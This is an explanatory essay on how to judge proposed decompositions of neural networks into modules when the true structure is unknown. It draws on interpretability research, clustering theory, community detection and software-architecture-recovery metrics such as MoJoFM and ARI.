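# How to judge a proposed decomposition of a neural network when its true modules are unknown

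## What a decomposition is, and why there is no answer key

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, not these computations. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until it performs well, and in almost all cases the developers do not know how the result works. The review describes reverse engineering as much the same job for an engine, a piece of software or a network. Engineers break the thing into simpler parts, guess what each part does, and test the guesses. A decomposition is any such division of a network or program into parts. A module is a part that, according to whoever proposed the decomposition, does a distinct job. Checking a decomposition is hard because there is no plan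 of the network to compare it with.

Even a very small network shows the difficulty. It takes two permutations (reorderings of, say, five items) and outputs the permutation that results from doing one after the other. Mathematicians can write each permutation as a matrix in several standard ways, called irreducible representations. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the network looks up these matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and converts the product back into a permutation. On this account, the natural way to sort its neurons is by representation.

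Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up and sorted the neurons differently. They noticed that a typical neuron takes only a few values, depending on which block of permutations, called a coset, the input belongs to. One such coset contains all permutations that put item 5 first. On their account, the neurons together test which cosets the answer belongs to, and enough of these tests identify the answer. When they removed every neuron that did not fit this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks.

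The two ways of sorting group neurons differently. Stander and colleagues found that neurons tied to one family of blocks can fall under either of two representations, depending on the training run, although they behave identically, so sorting by representation separates neurons that sorting by block keeps together. Yet both accounts looked sensible. Most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted the block account equally well, and Stander and colleagues could not reproduce the rest. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then found structure that both earlier teams had overlooked and that partly unifies the two accounts (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024). All three teams had advantages that researchers studying a language model lack: a single hidden layer, a task that mathematicians understand completely, and few enough inputs to try every one.

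### Units, and five ways of grouping them

A neural network passes lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. Each position in a list is a neuron. Weights, also called parameters, are numbers learned in training that determine how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. A transformer, the usual design for language models, has two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks process the information at each position. All of these components read from a shared running total and add their outputs to it, so researchers can draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever a later component reads what an earlier one wrote.

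The unit of a decomposition is the smallest thing it groups. Sharkey and colleagues review a good deal of evidence against using neurons, attention heads or layers, the obvious candidates. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and whole layers seem too coarse. Many researchers therefore work with directions, which are fixed patterns of activity across many neurons. A subspace is the set of all patterns that a few directions can combine to form.

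| Form | What it divides | Can parts share units? | What stays outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of neurons | Neurons | No; this is a partition | Usually nothing |
| Circuits | Components or neurons, and the edges between them | Yes, between circuits for different tasks | Most of the network |
| Subspaces | The activations of a layer | Not directions, but they can share every neuron | A residual subspace |
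| Sparse autoencoder features | The activations of a layer | Yes | Whatever the features fail to reconstruct |
| Parameter components | Weights | Yes; several components can each hold part of one weight | Nothing |

A clustering of neurons puts every neuron in exactly one group. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers say produces one behaviour, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits built from whole components overlap heavily across tasks, because they contain largely the same MLP blocks. Circuits built from single neurons differ between tasks, but they also vary from one example of a task to the next. The choice of unit could therefore reverse the answer to whether the model has a separate mechanism for each task.

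Subspaces are easiest to see with two neurons. Suppose one neuron holds *a* + *b* and the other holds *a* − *b*, and that one job needs *a* while another needs *b*. Each neuron carries information for both jobs, so sorting the neurons into groups can't separate the jobs. But half the sum of the two activations is *a* and half the difference is *b*, so a change of coordinates separates them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for such coordinates. They multiply a layer's activations by a matrix and divide the result into a block for one job, a block for another and a residual block for everything else. In the strictest version of the search, the matrix can only reorder neurons. In a looser version it can rotate the space, and in the loosest it can be almost any invertible matrix.

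A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to approximate each activation pattern as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. It has more features than the layer has neurons. The approximation error can matter. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with approximations from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training computation.

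Parameter components divide the weights themselves. If a weight is 5, one component might contribute 3 and another 2. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) require that the components add up to the original weights, which is called parameter faithfulness. They also want each component to be simple, and as few components as possible to matter on any input. Removing any combination of the other components should not change the output, even when an adversary picks the combination. They used the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

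### Ablation, patching, faithfulness and overlap

To ablate a unit is to remove its contribution to see what changes. The experimenter can set the unit to zero, to its average value, or to the value it takes on some other input (resampling). These methods can give completely different results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model for the capitals of countries, with two options per question, and picked out 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing. Their activations barely varied between questions, so the model seems to depend on a near-constant signal from them, and there is no sign that they hold information about particular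 capitals.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs, then repeats one run with a chosen unit's value copied in from the other. Yavuz used a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, which the model can reach only by way of Simba. Copying 12 neurons' values from a run on a simpler question, which asked for the film's main character, changed the riddle's answer from Scar to Simba. In one of the three models, four of the 12 were enough. Patching random neurons never flipped an answer on any riddle. But values from an unrelated riddle also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is simply disruption.

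Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that copying a value from a run on an altered input into a normal run tests whether the unit is necessary, while copying a normal value into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient.

Faithfulness is how well a circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour. To measure it, the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit and checks how much of the behaviour remains. If the full network gets 100 questions right and the circuit alone gets 95 of them right, the circuit is 95% faithful by that measure. High faithfulness is easy to achieve if nothing else is required, since the whole network is perfectly faithful to itself. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about complete decompositions. Someone could copy the network several times and call each copy a component,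 which would preserve every prediction without separating the network into different parts. The paper therefore also requires the components to overlap little.

The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, or IoU, which is the number of units two sets share divided by the number of distinct units in the two sets combined. If one circuit has edges *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and another has edges *c*, *d*, *e*, *f*, they share two edges out of six, so their similarity is 0.33. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify which of two people in a sentence is the recipient. They found one with 1,158 edges, then penalized reuse of those edges and found another with 1,289. The two share 96 edges out of 2,351, a similarity of 0.041, which is close to what chance would give. Each circuit gets every test sentence right when all other edges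 are set to zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports higher similarities, from 0.41 to 0.76, between circuits for variants of a single task.

### The older problem: recovering a program's architecture

Software engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Large programs outlive their documentation and the people who wrote them, but their maintainers still need to know what the main subsystems are. Architecture recovery means inferring those subsystems from the remaining code. According to *The Code of Theseus* (2026), the most widely used automated methods still cluster a dependency graph whose nodes are files, classes or functions.

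Makou and colleagues liken their field, interpretability, to recovering the high-level algorithms of a compiled program. A narrower analogy is with software architecture recovery. Both tasks involve many units with known connections, no trustworthy map, and a method that sorts the units into groups. They start to differ in where a map might come from.

We can ask a program's developers how it is divided into modules, but getting an accurate answer takes a long time. Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Impact of Code Dependencies on Software Architecture Recovery Techniques*, estimate that an experienced person needs about 100 hours to produce an accurate reference for a program of 70,000 to 280,000 lines. For the Chromium browser, with nearly ten million lines, it took them two years of regular meetings with the developers, who could then certify the result. Programs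 also carry other traces of their developers' intentions. Shtern and Tzerpos (2012), in *Clustering Methodologies for Software Engineering*, list folder layouts, design documents, release notes and the organisation of the team, since one developer usually looks after related components. A trained network has no author in this sense and no such traces. Its developers can explain how many layers they chose and why, but they have no privileged knowledge of what the neurons in layer 12 are for. Saved copies from earlier in training show how the weights changed, but nobody intended the individual changes.

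In other respects networks are easier to study than programs. An experimenter can switch off any neuron and rerun the model on thousands of inputs, whereas deleting a source file often just stops a program from compiling. But unlike a source file, a neuron is not a unit whose contents a person chose to keep together.

Checking a decomposition is awkward even when a system's authors can be asked about it. *Toward Experimental Evaluation of Subsystem Classification Recovery Techniques* (Lakhotia and Gravley, 1995) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which engineers who already know how a system divides into subsystems have no need to recover the division. Lakhotia and Gravley thought the problem superficial, because engineers can test a technique in controlled experiments on systems whose division they know, then use it on systems whose division they don't. This works if the known cases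 resemble the unknown ones, but Lakhotia and Gravley had doubts about that. Programs with well-documented modules are probably better designed than most, so they suggested treating success on them as an upper bound. The gap is likely to be wider for neural networks, because the ones whose structure is known tend to be small and built for such experiments.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

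People who argue over a decomposition may disagree about whether the network has modules at all, whether the decomposition finds them, or whether the decomposition is useful. Evidence about one of these questions can be very weak evidence about the others.

Most clustering algorithms return clusters for any input, so getting clusters from a network does not show that it has modules. Bushnaq and colleagues assume some modularity and acknowledge that without it nobody could decompose a network into separate working parts. Saha and colleagues test for modularity by looking for double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. They trained networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks and compared two that share no computation. In networks of one type, sorting the neurons by task gave no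 double dissociation, a score of 0.00. Rotating the space first raised the score to 0.37, and allowing any well-behaved linear map raised it to 0.47. A failure to find specialised neurons is therefore weak evidence that a network has no modules. The positive result is also limited, because the method searched for subspaces that would serve these two tasks.

Asking whether a decomposition finds the true modules assumes that true modules exist. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that one must first accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single correct decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and networks may be similar. Researchers have shown that several explanations fit some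 small networks equally well. A decomposition can also be right at one level of detail and arbitrary at another. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that SAE features that don't reappear when training is repeated can still reflect subspaces that do.

Usefulness is the most modest of the three and the easiest to measure. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, recommend treating SAE features as a pragmatically useful decomposition rather than a list of what the model truly uses. Wu and colleagues turned each explanation of the permutation network into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. A good explanation should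 make the guarantee tight and quicker to compute than trying every input. The program based on their own explanation ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could get no meaningful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. This is a reason to prefer their explanation that doesn't depend on an answer key, although more than half of the networks had no guarantee that strong.

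Most other evidence about decompositions is also indirect. The main kinds are:

1. theory about whether the stated criteria can single out one decomposition
2. comparison with a reference decomposition from some authority
3. scores computed from the decomposition itself
4. stability when the data, the random seed or the settings change slightly
5. agreement or disagreement between clustering methods
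6. intervention on the proposed parts
7. tests of whether circuits that look different compute the same thing
8. controlled tests on networks whose structure is known
9. use, meaning what the decomposition lets people predict and change

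## Theory: can there be one correct decomposition?

Suppose a network has one input *x*, which is either 0 or 1, and two hidden units that each copy it. The output unit adds the two copies and fires if the sum is at least 0.5, so it fires exactly when *x* is 1. If the second hidden unit is set to zero, the sum when *x* is 1 drops from 2 to 1, which is still enough, and the sum when *x* is 0 is still 0. The first hidden unit alone therefore reproduces the network's output perfectly, and by the same reasoning so does the second. Each is a minimal circuit, because the output unit never fires when both hidden units are zero. The two circuits share no hidden units, and neither hidden unit is necessary, since the other is enough.

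In this example, two circuits tie for the smallest that is perfectly faithful, and there is no reason to prefer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this kind of failure a lack of identifiability, a term from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. More data would not help here, because the example has only two possible inputs and all its weights are known.

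Restoring units in a corrupted run would help, though. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) studies the general form of the example, an OR gate, where any one of several inputs is enough. Searches that only corrupt units in a normal run can't fully recover such gates. In the example, a search like this deletes whichever copy it tries first and then has to keep the other. If both copies instead start at zero, restoring either one to its normal value brings back the output, so both count as part of the mechanism. In 30 repeats with different random seeds, searches that used both kinds of intervention found circuits that differed less from one another.

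So whether there is one correct decomposition depends on the criteria. Clustering theorists faced a more basic worry that sensible criteria might contradict each other.

### Kleinberg's theorem and a reply

A clustering function takes a set of items and the distances between them, and returns a partition. For neurons, the distance could be how differently two of them respond to the same inputs. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered three properties that such a function might have:

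- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the partition.
- Richness: for every possible partition, some set of distances produces it.
- Consistency: the partition stays the same if items in the same cluster move closer together and items in different clusters move further apart.

No function has all three properties. Two items are enough to show the conflict. Richness requires the function to join them at one distance and separate them at another. But two items have only one distance between them, so changing it only changes the scale, and scale invariance requires the grouping to stay the same.

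With more items, the proof also uses consistency. By richness, some set of distances D puts every item in its own cluster, and another set E puts all the items in one cluster. We can multiply E by a number large enough that each of its distances exceeds the matching one in D. By scale invariance, the enlarged E still gives one cluster. But we can also get the enlarged E from D by moving items in different clusters further apart, so by consistency every item must still be in its own cluster.

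These two partitions are extreme, but Kleinberg proved more generally that a function with scale invariance and consistency can never return one partition for some distances and a finer subdivision of it for others. This is a problem for anyone who expects modules to contain smaller modules. Giving up one of the three properties removes the conflict. A method that links all items closer than some fixed distance is rich and consistent, but its result depends on the unit of measurement. A method that keeps joining the nearest items until five clusters remain is scale-invariant and consistent, but it isn't rich because it can't return any other number of clusters.

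Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, blame the consistency axiom. They draw a data set with six clear clusters, then tighten the clusters and push them apart so that the data fall more naturally into three. The six-cluster grouping is no worse than before, but the three-cluster grouping is now better, and a function that satisfies the axiom cannot switch to it. *Clustering Redemption* raises the same objection with the example of a cluster that breaks into two as its items move closer together.

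Ackerman and Ben-David instead place the axioms on quality measures, which score a partition of a dataset. Consistency then requires only that the partition's score does not get worse, even if another partition's score improves more. They prove that the new axioms are compatible by giving a measure that satisfies them all. Each cluster has a central item, and the score is the average, over all other items, of the distance to the nearest centre divided by the distance to the second nearest, so lower is better. Rescaling the data does not change the score, because the scale factor cancels in the division. If distances are 1 within clusters and 10 between them, the score is 0.1. They add a fourth axiom, that the score must not depend on the identity of the items. Without it, a measure could double the score whenever two particular items were in different clusters.

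The four axioms are consistent with one another, but they do not determine a single correct partition. Several measures satisfy all four, and they reflect different ideas of what a cluster is. One depends on the longest step needed to get from item to item within a cluster, and another on how much nearer items are to their own cluster's centre than to the next nearest centre. A long thin chain of items can score well on the first and badly on the second. Kleinberg's theorem is about how a clustering method behaves across all possible data sets, so it does not settle whether a particular network has one division that is clearly better than the rest.

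### Labels are not communities

Another approach is to test methods on cases where the answer seems known. Researchers who divide graphs into clusters, called communities, often check them against labels the nodes already have. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) argue in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that such labels are not the true communities.

The main example is a karate club with 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers usually judge a method by whether it recovers the factions from the members' social ties. But under a standard statistical model, in which the chance of a tie depends only on the two members' groups, the most likely division is into leaders and followers. A variant that allows for some members having more ties than others favours a division closer to the factions, so it looks like the better model. If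 the records had named the club's four officers instead of the factions, the standard model might have looked better on the same graph. Even the faction labels don't always follow the ties. One member was closer to the president's group but joined the instructor's, because he was two weeks from his black belt exam and would otherwise have had to start again as a novice.

Other graphs have several good sets of labels. In a law firm with 71 lawyers, Peel and colleagues found that seniority, office and type of practice were each related to who was friends with whom, who gave advice to whom and who worked together. None of the three has a special claim to be the truth. (Experts can also give several valid decompositions of one program.)

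When the communities detected in a graph don't match the labels on its nodes, the method may be poor, the labels may be irrelevant to the ties between nodes, the labels and communities may reflect different aspects of the graph, or the graph may have no communities. Most researchers assume the method is poor. The same four explanations are possible when clusters of neurons don't match a list of tasks or topics.

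Peel and colleagues also prove that a graph alone cannot determine its true communities. Any graph could have come from a process that puts all nodes in one group and draws ties at random, or from one that puts each node in its own group and specifies every tie. Nobody would want either partition, so the proof alone is not very troubling. The karate club is more troubling because it has two partitions that people would want.

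Their other theorem is a "no free lunch" result. Averaged over all possible community detection problems, every method is equally accurate. The theorem holds only if the score doesn't favour particular answers in advance, and some common scores do. For example, three nodes can be partitioned in five ways. Under normalized mutual information, which measures how much one partition reveals about another, a method that ignores the graph and always leaves each node alone averages 0.66 out of 1 across the five possible correct partitions, while always putting the nodes in one group averages 0.20. Under an adjusted version of the score, both of these answers average 0.20 and the other three average 0, and even this difference vanishes quickly as graphs get larger.

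The theorem's average includes a huge number of problems that no one needs to solve, such as those whose right answer is a random assignment of nodes to clusters. On a narrower class of graphs, one method can be better than the others if its assumptions match how those graphs arise. The theorem therefore rules out a clustering algorithm that is best for everything, but not one that is best for trained transformers. However, choosing such an algorithm requires some idea of how modules shape a transformer.

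### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

A neural network provides much more evidence than a bare graph, because researchers can also experiment on it. Méloux and colleagues asked whether this extra evidence is enough to single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that got every answer right. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, by choosing a cut-off that turns its activations into 0s and 1s that are determined by the values of the neurons feeding into it. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8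 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

The algorithm-first search starts with a formula, such as "A or B, but not both", and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. To test whether some neurons hold the value of "A or B", the experimenter replaces their activations with those from a run on another input and checks whether the output matches the formula's result when the value of "A or B" is swapped in the same way. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the right output. Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula.

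These totals are less alarming once one looks at the explanations themselves. Méloux and colleagues give examples from another XOR network of the same size. One neuron's activity is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. The neuron computes "not both" if the cut-off is between the two lower levels, and "neither" if it is between the two upper levels. Each reading fits into a consistent explanation of the circuit, but the two readings conflict. The conflict comes from the rule that every neuron must be a logic gate, and it disappears if the neuron can instead represent the number of inputs that are 1.

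In the same network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth. The interventions eliminated 52 of them. The four that fitted can be mapped onto the network's neurons in a total of 12 ways. All four combine "A and B" with "A or B", but they differ in where the negations go and in whether "A or B" appears once or twice. In all 12 mappings the same neuron holds "A and B", while two other neurons can each hold "A or B", as in the two-copies example. These are incompatible explanations by Méloux and colleagues' definition, though an engineer might call them one explanation with a redundant part.

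The number of explanations grows quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they skipped the denser circuits. The median number of formula placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

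Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models may therefore have fewer explanations too, since they must fit many tasks into their weights. But a larger network that classified handwritten 0s and 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Yavuz also found alternatives in language models. In 17 of 28 cases where patching 12 neurons changed which answer a model preferred, two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 could each produce the change.

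Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. A pragmatist can say that a useful explanation need not be unique. Others might pick the sparsest circuit, but it seems odd to reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node, and in the experiments sparsity did not single out one circuit. A stricter causal standard would require an explanation to account for the whole network and give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out, so nobody could ignore the second copy in the two-copies example. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Finally, uniqueness may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

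### When the mapping does the work

The stricter causal standard comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a more complicated system. The swaps in the algorithm-first search are its usual test, and its weak point is the mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when this mapping can be arbitrarily complex. An alignment map rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. The experimenter swaps some of these coordinates between two runs, then converts the result back to ordinary activations. The coordinates are neurons if the map changes nothing, and directions in activation space if it is linear. A non-linear map can transform the activations in any reversible way.

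They proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
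5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because the activations still identify the input exactly. A sufficiently complicated map can use them to compute the algorithm's output after a swap, then produce activations that make the network give that output. Because the map does the computation, the experiment reveals very little about the network.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The hypothesized algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks the recipient. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, linear maps did much worse in the third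 layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held the comparisons. Non-linear maps did equally well in nearly every layer, so their results did not point to any location.

But these maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data, so a check on new names would have caught at least some of the spurious alignments. Linear maps also followed the largest model's real ability much more closely, and came near perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear view, but they admit they can't formally justify it.

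Linear maps are a sensible default, but an alignment that uses one still needs separate checks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that holds a causal variable in a non-linear form, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. However, *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps also create false pathways, such as one in which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Restricting the maps to rotations makes this less likely, but rotations miss meaningful variables in tasks that need more flexible maps.

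*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions without anyone knowing where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Identifying the modules also requires a mapping that gives each of these variables a separate block of the network's variables.

### How much ambiguity is left

Some decompositions are still better than others. Many explanations meet ordinary criteria, but many more fail, as most of the 56 XOR formulas did. The results that come closest to showing that all decompositions are equally good depend on an unrestricted map, or on an average over problems that nobody needs to solve.

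Some of the explanations that pass are also nearly the same. Causal abstraction gives only a yes or no. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes this because it makes partial or imperfect explanations hard to compare, and suggests using distances between the networks' computations. Such a graded measure could help group explanations that differ only in a negation or a spare neuron, and the number of groups would be more informative than the total number of explanations.

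Extra criteria can narrow the set further, as long as there is a reason for them beyond the wish for a single answer. In the two-copies example, a reasonable criterion is that an explanation should predict the result of every possible ablation. We can remove neither unit, the first, the second, or both, and only removing both stops the output from firing when *x* is 1. The explanation that the first unit produces the output wrongly predicts that removing that unit would stop it, and the same explanation for the second unit fails in the same way. The explanation that either unit is enough predicts all four results correctly, so the ambiguity came from asking for the smallest circuit.

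This criterion is hard to apply to large networks because each additional unit doubles the number of combinations to test. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but nobody can do this for a layer with thousands. Several explanations of a large network may therefore remain only because nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish them. If two explanations agree about every possible intervention, no such experiment exists, and researchers can use whichever is more convenient.

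## Comparison with a reference decomposition

Software engineers often test a clustering algorithm on a program that someone already understands. An expert divides the program into subsystems, and this division is the reference decomposition. The algorithm divides the same program without using it, and the experimenter measures how much the two results differ. According to York University's *Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms*, the principle behind such tests is that an algorithm's clusters should resemble those of some authority. Wu, Hassan and Holt (2005) call this resemblance authoritativeness.

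The test needs a measure of difference and a trustworthy reference. Both have caused problems, even for programs whose developers can answer questions.

### Counting moves and joins

*MoJo* (Tzerpos and Holt, 1999) defines the distance from partition A to partition B as the smallest number of moves and joins that turns A into B. A move transfers one unit from its cluster to another cluster or a new one. A join merges two clusters.

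Suppose an algorithm sorts eight files into {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, while the reference has {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}. Moving file 4 fixes everything, so the distance is 1. One misplaced file is a bigger error among eight files than among 8,000, so Wen and Tzerpos (2004), in *An effectiveness measure for software clustering algorithms*, turned the distance into a percentage:

MoJoFM(A, B) = (1 − MoJo(A, B) ÷ max MoJo(C, B)) × 100%

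The maximum is over every possible partition C of the same units, so it is the distance of the worst possible answer. In the example the maximum is 5, because one of the worst answers puts each file in its own cluster, and reducing those to three clusters takes five joins. The algorithm's result therefore scores 1 − 1/5, or 80%.

We can find the distance by labeling each recovered cluster with the reference cluster it shares the most units with. Units that don't belong to that reference cluster have to move, and recovered clusters with the same label have to join. Ties between labels have to be broken carefully, but *An optimal algorithm for MoJo distance* (Wen and Tzerpos, 2003) shows how to compute the exact distance in polynomial time, which makes the calculation practical for large programs.

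No single edit splits a cluster. York University's *Evaluating Software Clustering* (2007) gives two reasons. Two clusters can be joined in only one way, but the number of ways to split a cluster in two grows exponentially with its size. And a result that needs only joins to match the reference is just more detailed than the reference. Splitting a cluster therefore requires moving units out one at a time, which takes as many edits as there are units in the smaller piece. This makes the distance asymmetric. Joining two clusters of 100 units takes one edit, but separating them again takes 100.

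MoJoFM penalizes joins far too little when clusters are large. Suppose a reference decomposition divides 1,000 neurons into ten modules of 100. An algorithm finds every boundary between modules but also cuts each module in half, returning 20 clusters of 50. Ten joins repair this and the maximum distance is 990, so MoJoFM is 99%. Yet none of the 20 clusters is a module, and anyone who studied one would have only half a mechanism. Cutting each module into ten pieces still scores 91%, whereas merging the modules in pairs scores only 49%, because undoing the merges takes 500 moves.

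### Other ways to measure the difference

Lutellier and colleagues noticed the problem with cheap joins in large projects, and added two measures that don't use joins. Architecture-to-architecture similarity, or a2a, counts the clusters that someone would have to add or remove, the units they would have to add or remove, and the units they would have to move between clusters:

a2a(A, B) = (1 − edits(A, B) ÷ (build(A) + build(B))) × 100%

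Here edits(A, B) is the smallest number of these operations that turns A into B, and build(A) is the number needed to construct A from nothing, by adding each cluster, adding each unit and moving each unit into its cluster. To rejoin the modules cut in half, we move 500 neurons, half of each module, into the clusters that hold the other halves and delete the ten clusters left empty, which takes 510 edits. Building the two decompositions takes 2,020 and 2,010 operations, so a2a is 87%.

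Cluster-to-cluster coverage asks how many of the reference clusters the algorithm found. The overlap between a recovered cluster *a* and a reference cluster *b* is the number of units they share divided by the size of the larger one:

c2c(a, b) = |a ∩ b| ÷ max(|a|, |b|) × 100%

Coverage is the percentage of reference clusters whose overlap with some proposed cluster is above a threshold. Lutellier and colleagues used thresholds of 50%, 33% and 10%. If a decomposition splits every reference cluster in half, each half overlaps the whole by exactly 50%, so coverage is 0% at the 50% threshold and 100% at the 33% threshold.

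Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Software Architecture Recovery with Information Fusion*, brought in the adjusted Rand index (ARI), a standard measure for comparing partitions. It works with pairs of units:

ARI = (S − E) ÷ (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that are together in both decompositions, and E is the value of S expected by chance for clusters of these sizes. M is the number of pairs together in a decomposition, averaged over the two. A perfect match scores 1 and a chance match scores about 0. When each module is cut in half, S is 24,500, E is about 2,428 and M is 37,000, so ARI is 0.64.

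The following scores are for four wrong answers to the 1,000-neuron example:

| Recovered decomposition | MoJoFM | a2a | Coverage above 50% | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each module cut into 2 | 99% | 87% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Each module cut into 10 | 91% | 76% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Modules merged in pairs | 49% | 87% | 0% | 0.61 |
| All neurons in one cluster | 9% | 77% | 0% | 0.00 |

Here, a decomposition that contains no information gets an a2a score as high as 77%, because the sum in the denominator is so large that even terrible decompositions lose little. A score on any of these scales therefore means little without the scores of some trivial decompositions to compare it with.

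Zhang and colleagues found the same weaknesses by experiment. They took the reference decomposition of Hadoop, a data-processing system, and merged more and more of its clusters, which should make a sensible score fall steadily. MoJoFM and ARI did fall, but a2a fell much less. Coverage with a 10% threshold stayed at its maximum throughout, and with higher thresholds it fluctuated. They then generated data with nine well-separated clusters and used a standard algorithm to divide it into anywhere from one to 30 clusters. MoJoFM was close to 100% for every division into more than nine. They found no serious fault in ARI or in an adjusted a2a, which scales moves of units separately from additions and removals. However, they ran only two experiments, and they designed the adjusted a2a themselves.

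MoJoFM has another weakness when the two decompositions contain different units. Lutellier and colleagues point out that an algorithm could score 100% by returning a single cluster that contains only a file that isn't in the program. They reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by putting missing files into an extra cluster.

None of these measures accounts for the connections between units. EdgeSim measures the proportion of edges that are inside a cluster in both decompositions or between clusters in both. EdgeMoJo gives more weight to moving a unit if it has many more edges to one of the two clusters than to the other. Moving a unit with four edges to its new cluster and one to its old cluster counts as 1 + 3/5, or 1.6, instead of 1. But in experiments on real and synthetic data, EdgeMoJo was usually MoJo multiplied by a constant, and researchers at York University leave open whether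 edges are useful here. Shtern and Tzerpos also object that EdgeSim relies on the assumption that the expert's decomposition directly reflects the dependencies in the data.

Most measures also assume that no cluster contains smaller clusters. UpMoJo, an extension of MoJo, handles nested decompositions by adding an edit that moves a unit to a higher level. Lutellier and colleagues instead flattened the nested reference for Chromium, although the developers they spoke to at Google thought of the browser's architecture as nested.

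### How experts make a reference

In *A Framework for Obtaining the Ground Truth*, Garcia, Krka and colleagues (2012) distinguish an authoritative recovery from a ground-truth recovery, which involves an architect or engineer of the system. They found that existing ground-truth recoveries covered smaller systems or were very coarse. Their framework, which they tried on Hadoop, has rules for mapping code to components, some generic and others specific to the domain or application. In *Obtaining Ground-Truth Software Architectures*, Garcia, Krka and colleagues (2013) argued for building a suite of ground-truth recoveries, because recovery techniques were known to be inaccurate and were hard to evaluate without them.

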